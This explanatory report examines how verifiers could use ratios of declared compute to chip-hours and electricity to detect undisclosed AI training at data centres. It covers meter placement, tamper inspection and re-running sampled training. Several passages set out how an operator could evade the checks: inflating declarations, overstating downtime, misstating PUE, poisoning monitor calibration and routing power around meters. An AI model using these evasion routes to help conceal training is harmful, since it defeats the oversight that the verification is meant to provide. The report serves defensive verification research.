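# Using compute and energy ratios to detect undisclosed AI training

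## What the ratios measure and what they could reveal

Compute and energy ratios are a proposed way to check how an AI data centre was used. The company or agency that runs the site (the operator) tells an outside inspector (the verifier) how much computation the site performed over some period. The verifier divides that figure by something it can monitor itself, such as the hours the chips were active or the electricity they drew, and compares the result with what equipment of that kind normally achieves. If the result is well below normal, some of the chip time or electricity is unexplained by the declared computation.

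Interest in such a check comes from rules, some in force and some only proposed, that set duties or limits based on the amount of computation behind an AI system. Calls for AI agreements that outsiders could verify continued in 2026. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that agreements between states may become necessary as systems grow more capable, and that these would need credible monitoring to work.

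### Training, inference and the chips

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text, images or other data, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when someone types a question and the chips use the parameters to compute an answer. In both cases, nearly all of the computation is multiplying and adding long lists of numbers.

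That arithmetic suits specialised processors, mostly descendants of the graphics processing unit (GPU), far better than it suits ordinary ones, so large AI projects gather these chips by the thousand. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale use as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and they note that the leading projects were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Owners keep close count of such expensive equipment, and the industry bills for it by the chip-hour, one chip active for one hour. The chips also draw a great deal of power. Every operation costs some energy, so a site's total energy sets a budget for its total work, which is the starting point of Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

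The usual unit of AI computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures a rate. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the amount matters for a rule about the computation used in a training run, while the rate matters for a rule about how much capacity a customer may have at any one moment.

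Model FLOP are the operations a workload mathematically requires, each counted once. Hardware FLOP are the operations the chips execute. In training, hardware FLOP usually exceed model FLOP because recomputing an intermediate result is often faster than storing it and fetching it from memory. Dividing each count by the chips' theoretical maximum over the same period gives model FLOP utilisation (MFU) and hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU).

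Suppose a chip can perform at most 1,000 operations in a given interval. A training job needs 300 of them, 100 to run the model forward on its data and 200 to work backwards and calculate corrections to the model. To save memory, the chip repeats the 100 forward operations during the backward stage, so it executes 400 in total. Its hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU), which counts every executed operation, is 40%, and its model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which leaves out the repeated ones, is 30%. The chip's remaining capacity goes unused, perhaps because it is waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A power meter responds to all 400 executed operations, but an operator who describes the model and its data has in effect declared only the 300 that the job needs.

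The theoretical maximum also depends on the number format, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. For NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip, Kimpson and colleagues list published maxima of 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose circuits, and 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers on its specialised circuits. A utilisation figure therefore means little unless the number format is stated.

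### What each side knows

The verification literature calls the operator the "Prover", a term from computer security. The operator knows everything relevant: the model, the data, the code, the job schedule, and when the chips were idle. It also chooses the number format and how fast the chips run. It has good reasons to keep most of this secret, since model weights and algorithms are the most valuable things an AI company owns. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that verifiers test declarations with technology that reveals little more than whether the operator complied.

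The verifier has much less information: the declaration, a count of the chips, and whatever it can learn from its meters and records about how long they ran and how much electricity they used. In the set-up that Kimpson and colleagues analyse, it can observe only the total power draw, not the number of operations, the energy each one used, or how much of the power went to idling and cooling.

Chip-hours and kilowatt-hours are appealing measures largely because they reveal little about trade secrets. An operator that would never show its training code to a foreign inspector might accept an electricity meter. But the verifier also learns little from these measures about the work the chips are doing.

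### From a declaration to a ratio

A cloud provider that wants to know how much computation a customer used can multiply four things together. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

compute = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Avellar and Grunewald propose this calculation for audits of cloud companies, in case export rules eventually cap how much computation a company may supply to certain customers. The provider would work out the figure for each customer, add up the jobs, and check the sum against the chip-hours it billed. If it cannot measure utilisation, it would use a default value or infer one from power consumption. Avellar and Grunewald class these audits as novel, which in their scheme means that nobody uses them for export control today.

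A verifier of the kind considered here runs the same formula the other way round. It takes the operator's declared compute as the starting point and solves for utilisation:

implied utilisation = declared compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × active seconds × number of chips)

Utilisation is the chip-hour ratio (declared compute divided by chip-hours) as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. The verifier compares it with the utilisation expected for the type of work and machine involved. The energy ratio divides declared compute by kilowatt-hours instead, and its expected value depends on the energy used per operation, which varies with how the operator runs the work.

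To enforce a rule against large unapproved training runs, a verifier must establish that no such run took place, but nobody can inspect every possible hiding place. Baker and colleagues address this problem with what they call compute accounting. The verifier estimates the total compute a site used and checks that declared work explains nearly all of it. If it does, too little compute is left over for a large undeclared job to have run anywhere on the site. Earlier writers had used the term more narrowly, for estimating how much compute a customer consumed, and Baker and colleagues added the comparison with declared work. They describe three ways to make that comparison: by chip-hours, by electricity and by the pattern of power draw over time.

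Utilisation is the weak point in the formula. A verifier can establish peak speed, time and the number of chips with some effort. Utilisation is the remaining term, so any error or concealment ends up in its value. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the implementation.

### An example site, and the legal thresholds

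For example, a site with 100,000 NVIDIA H100-class chips, all active for 90 days, would accumulate 2.16 × 10⁸ chip-hours. Each chip has a theoretical maximum of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, or 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so the site could in theory perform about 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the period. Real sites fall well short of this. At an MFU of 40%, somewhat below the roughly 50% that Baker and colleagues regard as common for training, the site would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ model FLOP.

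Legal thresholds are of the same order. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. US Executive Order 14110, which for a time required developers to report models above that same threshold, counted integer as well as floating-point operations. Under all of these rules, developers do the first count themselves.

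For the example site, 10²⁶ FLOP is 13% of the theoretical maximum and 10²⁵ is 1.3%. At 40% utilisation, the whole site would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP and just under three days to perform 10²⁵. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a verifier would therefore have to account for slightly more than two thirds of the chip-hours. To rule out one of 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would have to account for about 97% of them, and more if the hidden run might have been more efficient than the declared ones. Because utilisation varies so widely, ruling out the larger run looks hard, and ruling out the smaller one with a ratio alone looks infeasible, at least at a site this large.

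The thresholds also apply to the cumulative training of one model, whereas a ratio covers everything a site did. A site can pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter by answering customers' questions, without training anything. Conversely, a developer can spread one training run over several sites or reporting periods, so that the gap in each site's or period's figures is smaller than the threshold.

### Three readings of a low ratio

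Suppose the operator of the example site declares 2.0 × 10²⁶ model FLOP for the 90 days. That is about 9.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per chip-hour, an implied utilisation of 26%. The verifier had expected 40%, and the shortfall of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP is just large enough to contain a training run above the Californian threshold.

The site may simply have been inefficient. Its chips may have waited on a slow network or been held up by faulty ones, or the engineers may not have tuned the code yet. An operator serving customers may also deliberately run its chips below their best throughput to keep response times short. An MFU of 26% is unremarkable given the range above. Baker and colleagues worry that if a verifier guards against cheating by assuming very good utilisation, honest operators will be unable to account for all their compute. They suggest basing the expected value on what operators can achieve in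 practice and giving technical help to sites that fall short of it.

The site may instead have done undeclared work. In that case, the declared jobs ran at 40% and took up 65% of the chip-hours, and the remaining 76 million chip-hours went to work the operator left out. That work could have been a forbidden training run, but it could also have been inference or something unrelated to AI, since data-centre GPUs serve other kinds of computing.

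The remaining possibility is a false declaration. The operator ran no second job and trained the model it declared, but used 50% more data than it admitted. An arithmetic error in the declaration would look the same. The missing operations are still undeclared compute, but the verifier needs to re-examine the known job, because searching the schedule for an unknown one would find nothing.

The 26% figure is equally consistent with each of these explanations and with mixtures of them. A site that really ran at 33% would have done about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all, so a mediocre operator could be hiding a job half the size of the threshold, with the low figure attributed to inefficiency. The verifier needs evidence other than the ratio to choose between the explanations.

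False declarations are more dangerous when they overstate the work done, because an operator can hide undisclosed training by inflating its declared work until the ratio looks normal. In the example, it would claim 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP after doing 2.0 × 10²⁶ of legitimate work and 1.1 × 10²⁶ of undisclosed work, and the verifier would see a normal 40%. The numerator can therefore only include work that the operator can substantiate. Kimpson and colleagues explicitly assume that the declared computation really ran, and say that a power meter cannot confirm this. Confirming it requires another method, such as re-running samples of the declared training on a computer that both sides trust. Overstatement does have a limit, because an implied utilisation higher than any known technique can reach would suggest either an inflated declaration or chips missing from the inventory.

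### How much, not what kind, and only at known sites

Even a perfect ratio would measure only the amount of computation. An operator could declare 10²⁶ FLOP of inference and instead use the same chips and the same number of operations to train a model, without changing the chip-hours or the declared total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) addresses this substitution with a statistical test based on the shape of the power draw over time. The test compares a facility that runs its declared workload with one that has replaced inference with a training run.

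The ratio can also be applied only to a known site. Baker and colleagues split the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared large-scale work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Compute accounting helps only with the third. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all the data passing in and out of a cluster, also excludes undeclared computing resources entirely from its scope.

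This limits the value of measuring known sites more precisely. A violator will exploit whichever of the four tasks the verifier performs worst, so Baker and colleagues estimate that the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it through that task. If a state could build a secret data centre without much risk, it would have little reason to hide work in a metered one. They add that a violator might also split the work between the two and go unnoticed in both.

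### Why researchers account for compute

AI development uses several resources, and a verifier could in principle try to account for any of them. Baker and colleagues compare six of them by how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how large its physical footprint is. Accounting for a specialised resource lets the verifier leave unrelated activities alone, and a resource with a large footprint is difficult to hide.

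High-end AI chips are reasonably specialised and have a reasonably large physical footprint. Algorithms are specialised, but they take up almost no space, and a person can carry one out of the building on a memory stick. Training data has the same drawback and is less specialised. Skilled staff fall in between. Water is a poor choice because it has many other uses and because some data centres cool themselves with chillers and consume hardly any. Electricity has a large footprint, since generating large amounts of it requires power plants, but nearly everything else in an economy uses it too. A verifier that tried to trace all of a country's power to its uses would intrude on a great deal of business unrelated to AI.

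These ratings are coarse ("relatively large", "somewhat"), and they support a claim about intrusiveness more than one about accuracy. I/O, staff and money may still be useful evidence. But the ranking seems right, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a similar view by a different argument. It argues that states can place verifiable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms because chips are physical assets.

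The more serious objection is that FLOP are a proxy for what regulators care about. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same computation, so a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP permits a stronger model each year. Even an accurate count of operations can therefore miss the danger a rule is meant to address. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that algorithmic progress may be rapid. Baker and colleagues concede that no fixed amount of compute will hold back a given capability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to oversee the newest and largest systems while other defences catch up.

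Even when the accounting is done in compute, electricity readings can help check the declared figures. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers ten methods and lists energy monitoring among the "national technical means", which a state can use without the other side's permission, alongside satellite imagery, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. The paper describes a government monitoring another country's grid through espionage or with its own devices. It cites a precedent that also used a ratio to test a declaration, in which economists compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues thought that a reasonably accurate energy total could yield a reasonable approximation of the FLOP a facility had completed. They warned, however,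 that coarse readings might catch only large violations, and that an operator could mask its consumption or put the data centre inside a power plant.

Such grid data remains useful mainly for finding sites. Harack and colleagues argue that power readings at this scale reveal very little about the computations but can help expose data centres that a state failed to disclose. For sites already on the list, Baker and colleagues place the meter on the power supply of individual servers or even individual chips, and use its readings to test a declaration. The narrower the boundary, the less energy the verifier has to estimate and subtract for cooling, networking and ordinary processors to find how much the AI chips used. However, narrower boundaries require more equipment, and more of it inside the operator's own racks.

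## Collecting the monitoring data

The chip-hour ratio requires the number of chips, their types and the hours they were active. The energy ratio requires the energy used, in kilowatt-hours. Both also require the number format used in the computation, a declaration of the workload, and records of downtime. A verifier can count chips and measure hours and energy with its own staff and instruments. The operator initially reports the number format, workload and downtime, so the verifier needs some way to test those claims.

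### Chips, hours and downtime

Counting the chips in a data centre depends more on access than on technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors who visit the site, count the chips and set up cameras to confirm that none leave. This could start immediately if the operator agreed. They also consider checking each chip's location remotely. The chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it is. This would avoid a visit, but the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

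Inspectors also need to know each chip's type, because the theoretical maximum depends on it. The manufacturer's specifications may not be reliable, since the manufacturer may be from the operator's own country and may have understated what the chip can do. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known reference samples or, for more precision, stripping some down layer by layer and scanning them.

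If a chip is missing from the inventory, its hours are missing from the chip-hour total and its work is missing from the declaration, so the chip-hour ratio still looks normal. But any meter upstream of the chip records its electricity use, which affects the energy ratio. Energy data is therefore a useful check on the chip count, even for a verifier that relies mainly on chip-hours.

To measure active hours, Baker and colleagues propose an electricity meter on the power distribution unit that feeds each server. The meter doesn't need to be very precise, because it only has to distinguish a busy server from an idle one. But "active" still has to be defined. Kimpson and colleagues recorded between 63 and 96 W from a single idle A100, with the highest reading just after heavy work. A server also typically holds eight AI chips, so a reading somewhat above idle could mean one busy chip or eight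 lightly loaded ones. The safest rule is probably to count every hour that a chip had power as active unless the operator proves otherwise.

Under that rule, the operator gains by exaggerating downtime, because every chip-hour it reports as an outage drops out of the denominator and raises the implied utilisation. On the example site, 1% of the chip-hours is 2.16 million, enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Falsely claiming slightly more than 3% downtime would therefore hide a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

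The operator writes its own job logs, so they cannot prove that a server was off or that its work was lost. A server's power meter can show that the server was off, but not that it was on and achieved nothing. After a crash, for example, a training job restarts from its last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since then. The chips run at full speed both times, but a count based on the finished model includes that work only once. An honest operator would have to declare the lost work separately and keep the abandoned copies as evidence.

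### Where to put the electricity meter

NVIDIA's data-centre chips already report their energy use through a built-in counter. The counter costs nothing extra, but the operator controls the chip and the software that reads it, so the verifier would have to trust the operator's equipment. The counter's accuracy is also uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues, who used it for laboratory measurements, found no published accuracy specification for the A100's version, so they adopted a tolerance of ±5% from the documentation for much older chips.

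An external meter solves the trust problem, but its reading includes everything downstream. The table compares four meter positions at the example site, assuming eight chips per server and four servers per rack.

| Position | Instruments | Main source of error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | A few | Cooling, power conversion and all other uses on the site; on-site generation | Low |
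| Building | A few per building | Cooling and power conversion within the building | Low |
| Rack or server | About 3,100 racks or 12,500 servers | Ordinary processors, memory, networking and fans | Moderate; equipment in the operator's halls |
| Single chip | 100,000 | The instrument itself | High; may require redesigned servers |

According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, but measuring single chips precisely may require fitting a component between each chip and its power supply. Monitoring every data-centre AI chip this way would take millions of these components. The errors are harder to quantify. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work could be hidden on one chip despite an energy reading, but left the calculation for a whole facility as an open problem, partly because the operator can choose how to spread its declared work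 across the chips.

A verifier with no access to the site can get readings at the grid connection only through the utility or by espionage. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that this limits power monitoring in adversarial settings, where the utility may be unwilling to help.

### A worked example: an error in PUE

The verifier calculates the electricity used for computing by dividing the grid reading by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total electricity divided by the electricity the computing equipment uses. Suppose the example site's computing load is 1.4 kW per chip, or 140 MW in total. The operator states a PUE of 1.25, which is consistent with the 175 MW shown on the meter at the grid connection.

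If the true PUE is 1.20, the declared equipment needs only 168 MW. The other 7 MW could power something else while the grid reading still matches the declaration. That is 5% of the computing load, enough for 5,000 chips at 1.4 kW each, or about 4,200 if the power must also cover their cooling. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, 4,200 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. The operator could also use the power to run declared chips that it claims were idle.

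PUE could be misstated by 0.05 without fraud, because cooling needs change with the weather and the equipment's workload, and an annual average could easily be that far off in a particular quarter. To hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same way, the operator would have to misstate PUE by more than 0.3, which engineers who had inspected the cooling plant would probably notice.

The assumed 1.4 kW per chip is probably high. NVIDIA rates its eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, excluding network switches and storage. *How to Catch a GPU* uses a figure of about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-class chips, or 1 kW each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 3 drew about 110 MW including cooling, or 1.1 kW per chip if the run used 100,000 chips. But the result of 5,000 hidden chips does not depend on this assumption.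 At 1 kW per chip, the same percentage error would conceal 5 MW, which is still enough to power 5,000 chips.

### Metering racks and single chips

A meter at the rack avoids the PUE problem because it excludes the power used by the cooling plant and lost in the transformers. It still measures more than the AI chips. An H100 draws up to 700 W, half of the assumed 1.4 kW, and the rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, networking, fans and losses in power conversion. The verifier has to estimate how much power goes to the rest, although this should vary less with the weather than cooling does.

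Researchers disagree about how close to the chips a verifier will realistically be able to take measurements. Baker and colleagues prefer measuring at the server or the chip, but accept that one sensor per rack could be enough if larger errors are tolerable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* predicts that meters that can be added to existing sites and secured against tampering will be at the rack or the facility input. For the two ratios, metering racks or servers looks like the best compromise because it removes the largest uncertain quantity and leaves the servers unmodified.

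In a single-chip experiment reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a current probe clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference at about 200,000 samples per second. Under the paper's proposal, the verifier would own the probe and the operator would control only the software on the chip.

The probe was easy to fit partly because this version of the H200 is a plug-in card with its own power cable. Chips in large training clusters usually sit on a shared board and draw their power through it, so there is no separate cable to clamp. The probe was built to recognise types of work, and it cannot produce the total in kilowatt-hours required for the energy ratio, because it registers fluctuations in current rather than the steady level and does not measure voltage.

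Kimpson's results also show that an operator could weaken a monitor calibrated on its premises by secretly running some training during the calibration. The method compares live readings with earlier recordings of permitted work on the same chip, and it sets the alarm level so that about 5% of the recorded samples would exceed it. Hidden training in those recordings could raise that level. Adding 18 five-second samples of training (about 90 seconds) to 340 samples of permitted work (about 28 minutes) made the monitor miss every sample of one hidden training job. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of training that ran openly on its own, so a routine test would not have revealed the fault.

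The operator could use the same trick on simpler calibrations. If it controls the equipment while a verifier measures the site's PUE or a server's idle power, it may be manipulating the readings. The verifier could calibrate on its own hardware instead, but would then have to show that the results apply to the operator's chips.

### Protecting the measurements from both sides

A meter at the grid connection does not measure electricity from other sources. Data centres usually keep enough backup generators to carry their load through a power cut, so much of the equipment for an unmetered supply is already there for legitimate reasons. The verifier would need to meter the generators' output or track their fuel, and do the same for any power plant on the site. Batteries matter less for an energy total because, apart from some losses, they only shift when the site draws power.

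Rack meters measure the load wherever the power comes from, but an operator could run a cable around them. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the metered power with the site's electrical equipment, cooling equipment and heat output. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the 7 MW in the PUE example would have to leave the building as about 7 MW of extra heat.

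How often to take readings depends on the instrument. An ordinary electricity meter adds up consumption continuously, so a monthly reading loses nothing from the total. Instruments that record power at particular moments can miss whatever happens in between. For these, Baker and colleagues give two options. Readings can be regular and so frequent that slowing the work down before each one would be impractical, or they can be random and numerous enough to keep the error small. If chips are busy 90% of the time, 900 independent random checks would estimate that share with a standard error of one percentage point. Over 90 days, that is ten checks a day. (Recognising the cycles of training in a power trace takes much faster sampling, at least twice a second.)

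The verifier also has to know that nobody has altered the meters. A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of having been opened, so someone has to inspect it. A tamper-proof enclosure is supposed to prevent interference, but is much harder to build. Inspectors would only need to examine a random sample of the enclosures. To hide 10²⁵ FLOP on the example site in 90 days, an operator would have to falsify the readings of about 400 of the 12,500 servers, or just over 3%. If a share *f* of the meters has been altered, inspecting *n* of them at random finds at least one altered meter with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. About 90 inspections would therefore give a 95% chance of finding one, provided that the inspectors recognise tampering when they see it.

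The operator may worry that a device inside a server could contain a transmitter or a means of sabotage. Even a genuine sensor may reveal too much. Kimpson and colleagues cite work in which outsiders recovered the architecture of AI models from a chip's magnetic emissions. Faster and closer measurements help the verifier, but they also give the operator more reason to refuse them.

Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, published design. The operator could scan the devices before installation and take apart a random sample. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read the logs on site in the operator's presence, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. These measures seem practical for a few thousand rack meters but would take considerable work for a hundred thousand chip-level sensors.

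### Checking the declaration

To support its declared compute, the operator has to describe each job in enough detail for someone else to count the operations. For a standard language model, the training compute is roughly

model FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words or fragments of words the model trained on. A declaration of 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP could describe a model with one trillion parameters and about 33 trillion tokens. Baker and colleagues also suggest measuring the operations with software or hardware counters while re-running part of the job.

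The declaration must also include the number format, because an electricity meter can't detect it. On the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules when the format was unrestricted, but only from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules when the work used 16-bit floating-point numbers. Knowing the format cut the range from a factor of about 25 to a factor of 2. For their main results, they assume that whatever method confirms the declared work can also confirm its format.

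The usual proposal for confirming training is to repeat parts of it. During the run, the operator regularly saves the model's parameters and keeps the data, code and random settings used between one saved copy and the next. It gives the verifier cryptographic hashes of these records. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the hash, but the hash does not reveal the contents. Later, the verifier picks random segments of the run between saved copies, and the operator produces the records for each one. A trusted computer confirms that the records match the hashes, then repeats the training from one saved copy to see whether it arrives at the next.

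The formula for inspecting meters also applies here. If 5% of the segments are fictitious and a re-run always exposes them, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. With the run divided into 10,000 segments, the checks would take about 0.6% of the original compute. For the declared 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is nearly 400 H100-class chips working for 90 days. Using more segments reduces the compute needed for the checks, but the operator has to store a copy of the model for each segment.

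A re-run does not always expose a fictitious segment. Rounding errors make training on GPUs slightly unpredictable, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match, and an operator may be able to exploit that tolerance. The operator could also encode a finished set of parameters in the training data and have the code copy them into place, which would look like training without most of the computation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to follow the recognised structure of a training algorithm and replacing the operator's routine for calculating corrections with one known to be valid, but they regard reliable tests for such fakes as an open research problem. The verifier must also check that the operator has not counted the same operations twice.

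Inference needs different records because it produces answers for users rather than a series of saved models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that hashes all traffic on the data centre's external connections. The operator stores the original traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes. If the verifier challenges a hash, the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which can repeat the inference and compare the answers. Exact repetition appears feasible if the operator records its random settings, replays whole batches of requests and uses integer arithmetic.

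The device splits the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator can see every bit the verifier receives and confirm that no business data is among them. According to the paper, a demonstration device should cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant to stop the operator from sending the results of secret computation out of the data centre over the monitored connections without leaving a record, but it would not directly prevent the computation itself.

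### Keeping trade secrets

A re-run could expose the operator's model, data and code, so Baker and colleagues propose doing it on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that each side secures against the other. The verifier supplies and runs the machines so that it can trust the results. The operator controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people on the way out. Ideally, the only information to leave the building is whether the check passed or failed.

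User data poses another problem because conversations with an AI system may include medical or classified information. Operators could store this data for only a few days, keep it encrypted in the user's own country, or retain a random sample that the verifier selects by hash without seeing the contents. Exempting small customers would reduce the burden, but Baker and colleagues warn that it could weaken the accounting. The operator could free some chips for other work by serving these customers a slightly smaller model than it claimed, and they might not notice.

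Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Without it, the verifier has much less reason to accept the declared compute. They think more physical access can often substitute for missing technology, which may be true for chips and meters but probably isn't for training code.

### What existing laws collect

The EU already gathers some of the energy data. Under its revised Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that fills in the details, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing power demand must report every year to a European database, unless they are used only for defence or civil protection. They report their total electricity use and the amount their computing equipment used, which together give the PUE. The example site would be far above the reporting threshold. But the figures are annual, so they are of limited use for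 checking a particular quarter. They also don't separate AI chips from other computing equipment, and they come from the operator.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computation used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. Such an estimate would be useless for the energy ratio, because its numerator and denominator would come from the same information.

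The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on these duties allow providers to estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30%. One method in the guidelines counts operations from the model's structure, much like the formula above. Another uses the formula already given for a cloud customer's compute. A verifier could not use a figure from this second method in the chip-hour test, because dividing it by the chip-hours would return the utilisation the provider had entered.

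The 30% margin is meant for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it is probably tight enough for most models. But it is too loose to account for a whole site's compute. A 30% error on the example site's 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly enough to hide a training run at the Californian threshold.

Neither set of EU rules requires operators to report an inventory of AI chips at each site, the chips' active hours, the number format of each job, downtime records or hashes of the underlying files, and no other law in force appears to require operators to give these to a verifier. The EU rules also don't provide for readings from a meter outside the operator's control. The two sets of data are difficult to combine because the energy reports describe sites and the AI Act's documentation describes models. To calculate either ratio, a verifier would also need a record of which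 models ran at which site and when.

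## Checking declared compute against chip-hours

Once the verifier has a substantiated declaration and a count of chip-hours, it can work out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues list this as Option A among their three ways of doing compute accounting:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (theoretical FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

The declared model FLOP come from the substantiated declaration. The theoretical FLOP per chip-hour are the chip's maximum speed per second in the relevant number format, multiplied by 3,600. The assumed MFU is the share of that maximum that the verifier thinks a competent operator could reach on this type of work. The verifier subtracts the result from the chip-hours it counted.

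Baker and colleagues recommend estimating both terms in the denominator on the high side. An operator that runs more efficiently than the verifier assumed finishes its declared work early and can use the remaining credited hours for something else. For example, if the verifier assumes an MFU of 26% and the operator achieves 40%, the operator can use 35% of the credited hours for undeclared work without creating a discrepancy. Assuming a high MFU prevents this, but it also leaves more of an honest operator's hours unexplained.

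### The example site at four assumed values

The example site accumulated 2.16 × 10⁸ chip-hours, and its operator declared 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour and an assumed MFU of 40%, the declared work needs

2.0 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × 0.40) ≈ 1.40 × 10⁸ chip-hours,

or 65% of the total. The table repeats the calculation for other values. The last column assumes that a hidden run would have the same MFU as the declared work.

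| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over | Largest hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 100% | None | None |
| 30% | 87% | 29 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 65% | 76 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 50% | 52% | 104 million | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

An honest operator whose chips really ran at 26% would produce exactly the same record, whichever row the verifier chose.

Each percentage point of assumed MFU adds 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the possible hidden run, because that is 1% of the site's theoretical maximum. To rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the site's implied utilisation must be no more than 13 points below the assumed value, and for 10²⁵ FLOP, no more than 1.3 points below. If the verifier assumes 40%, an honest operator must average at least 27% over all its active hours to rule out the larger run and 38.7% to rule out the smaller one. If the verifier assumes 50%, the figures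 are 37% and 48.7%. Smaller sites have wider margins. With a tenth of the chips, the verifier could rule out the 10²⁵ run even if utilisation were 13 points below the assumed value.

### Utilisation in large training runs

In 2024, Meta reported an MFU of 38–43% for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s. An operator with those results would pass the 10²⁶ test even with an assumed MFU of 50%. Some more recent MFU figures are much lower.

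Reflection AI, a developer of openly released models, describes a pretraining run on 6,144 chips in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). MFU during pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model, was 21% when the run was going smoothly and 18% averaged over all the steps the chips executed, including the slow periods after restarts. In the next stage, which used more specialised data, median MFU was 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with sequences of 512,000. The last figure is probably too low because Reflection AI left out attention, the operations that relate tokens to one another. Attention was about 2% of the total operations in pretraining, but its share usually grows as sequences get longer.

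These percentages cover only the time when the chips were executing training steps, so a verifier would have to adjust them before comparing them with chip-hours. Steps that contributed to the finished model took up 77% of the 21.9 days of pretraining. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of the theoretical maximum for the whole period. At an assumed MFU of 40%, Option A would account for only about 35% of the run's chip-hours. The rest could be enough for a hidden run of nearly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost twice the compute used to pretrain Beam. Reflection AI also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, and a verifier would need a separate declaration of that use.

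The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports a similarly low MFU of around 11% over several weeks at xAI, which had about 500,000 NVIDIA chips at the time. This is weaker evidence than a technical report because it rests on one person's account of an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called 11% appallingly low, but also said most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get above 40%.

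Economists and forecasters must assume a utilization rate to convert compute into cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 15–35% for pretraining at two Chinese developers. They estimate that the final runs behind released models took 10–23% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu expect this other work to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between experiments. It would also be tedious to declare, since it consists of many small jobs.

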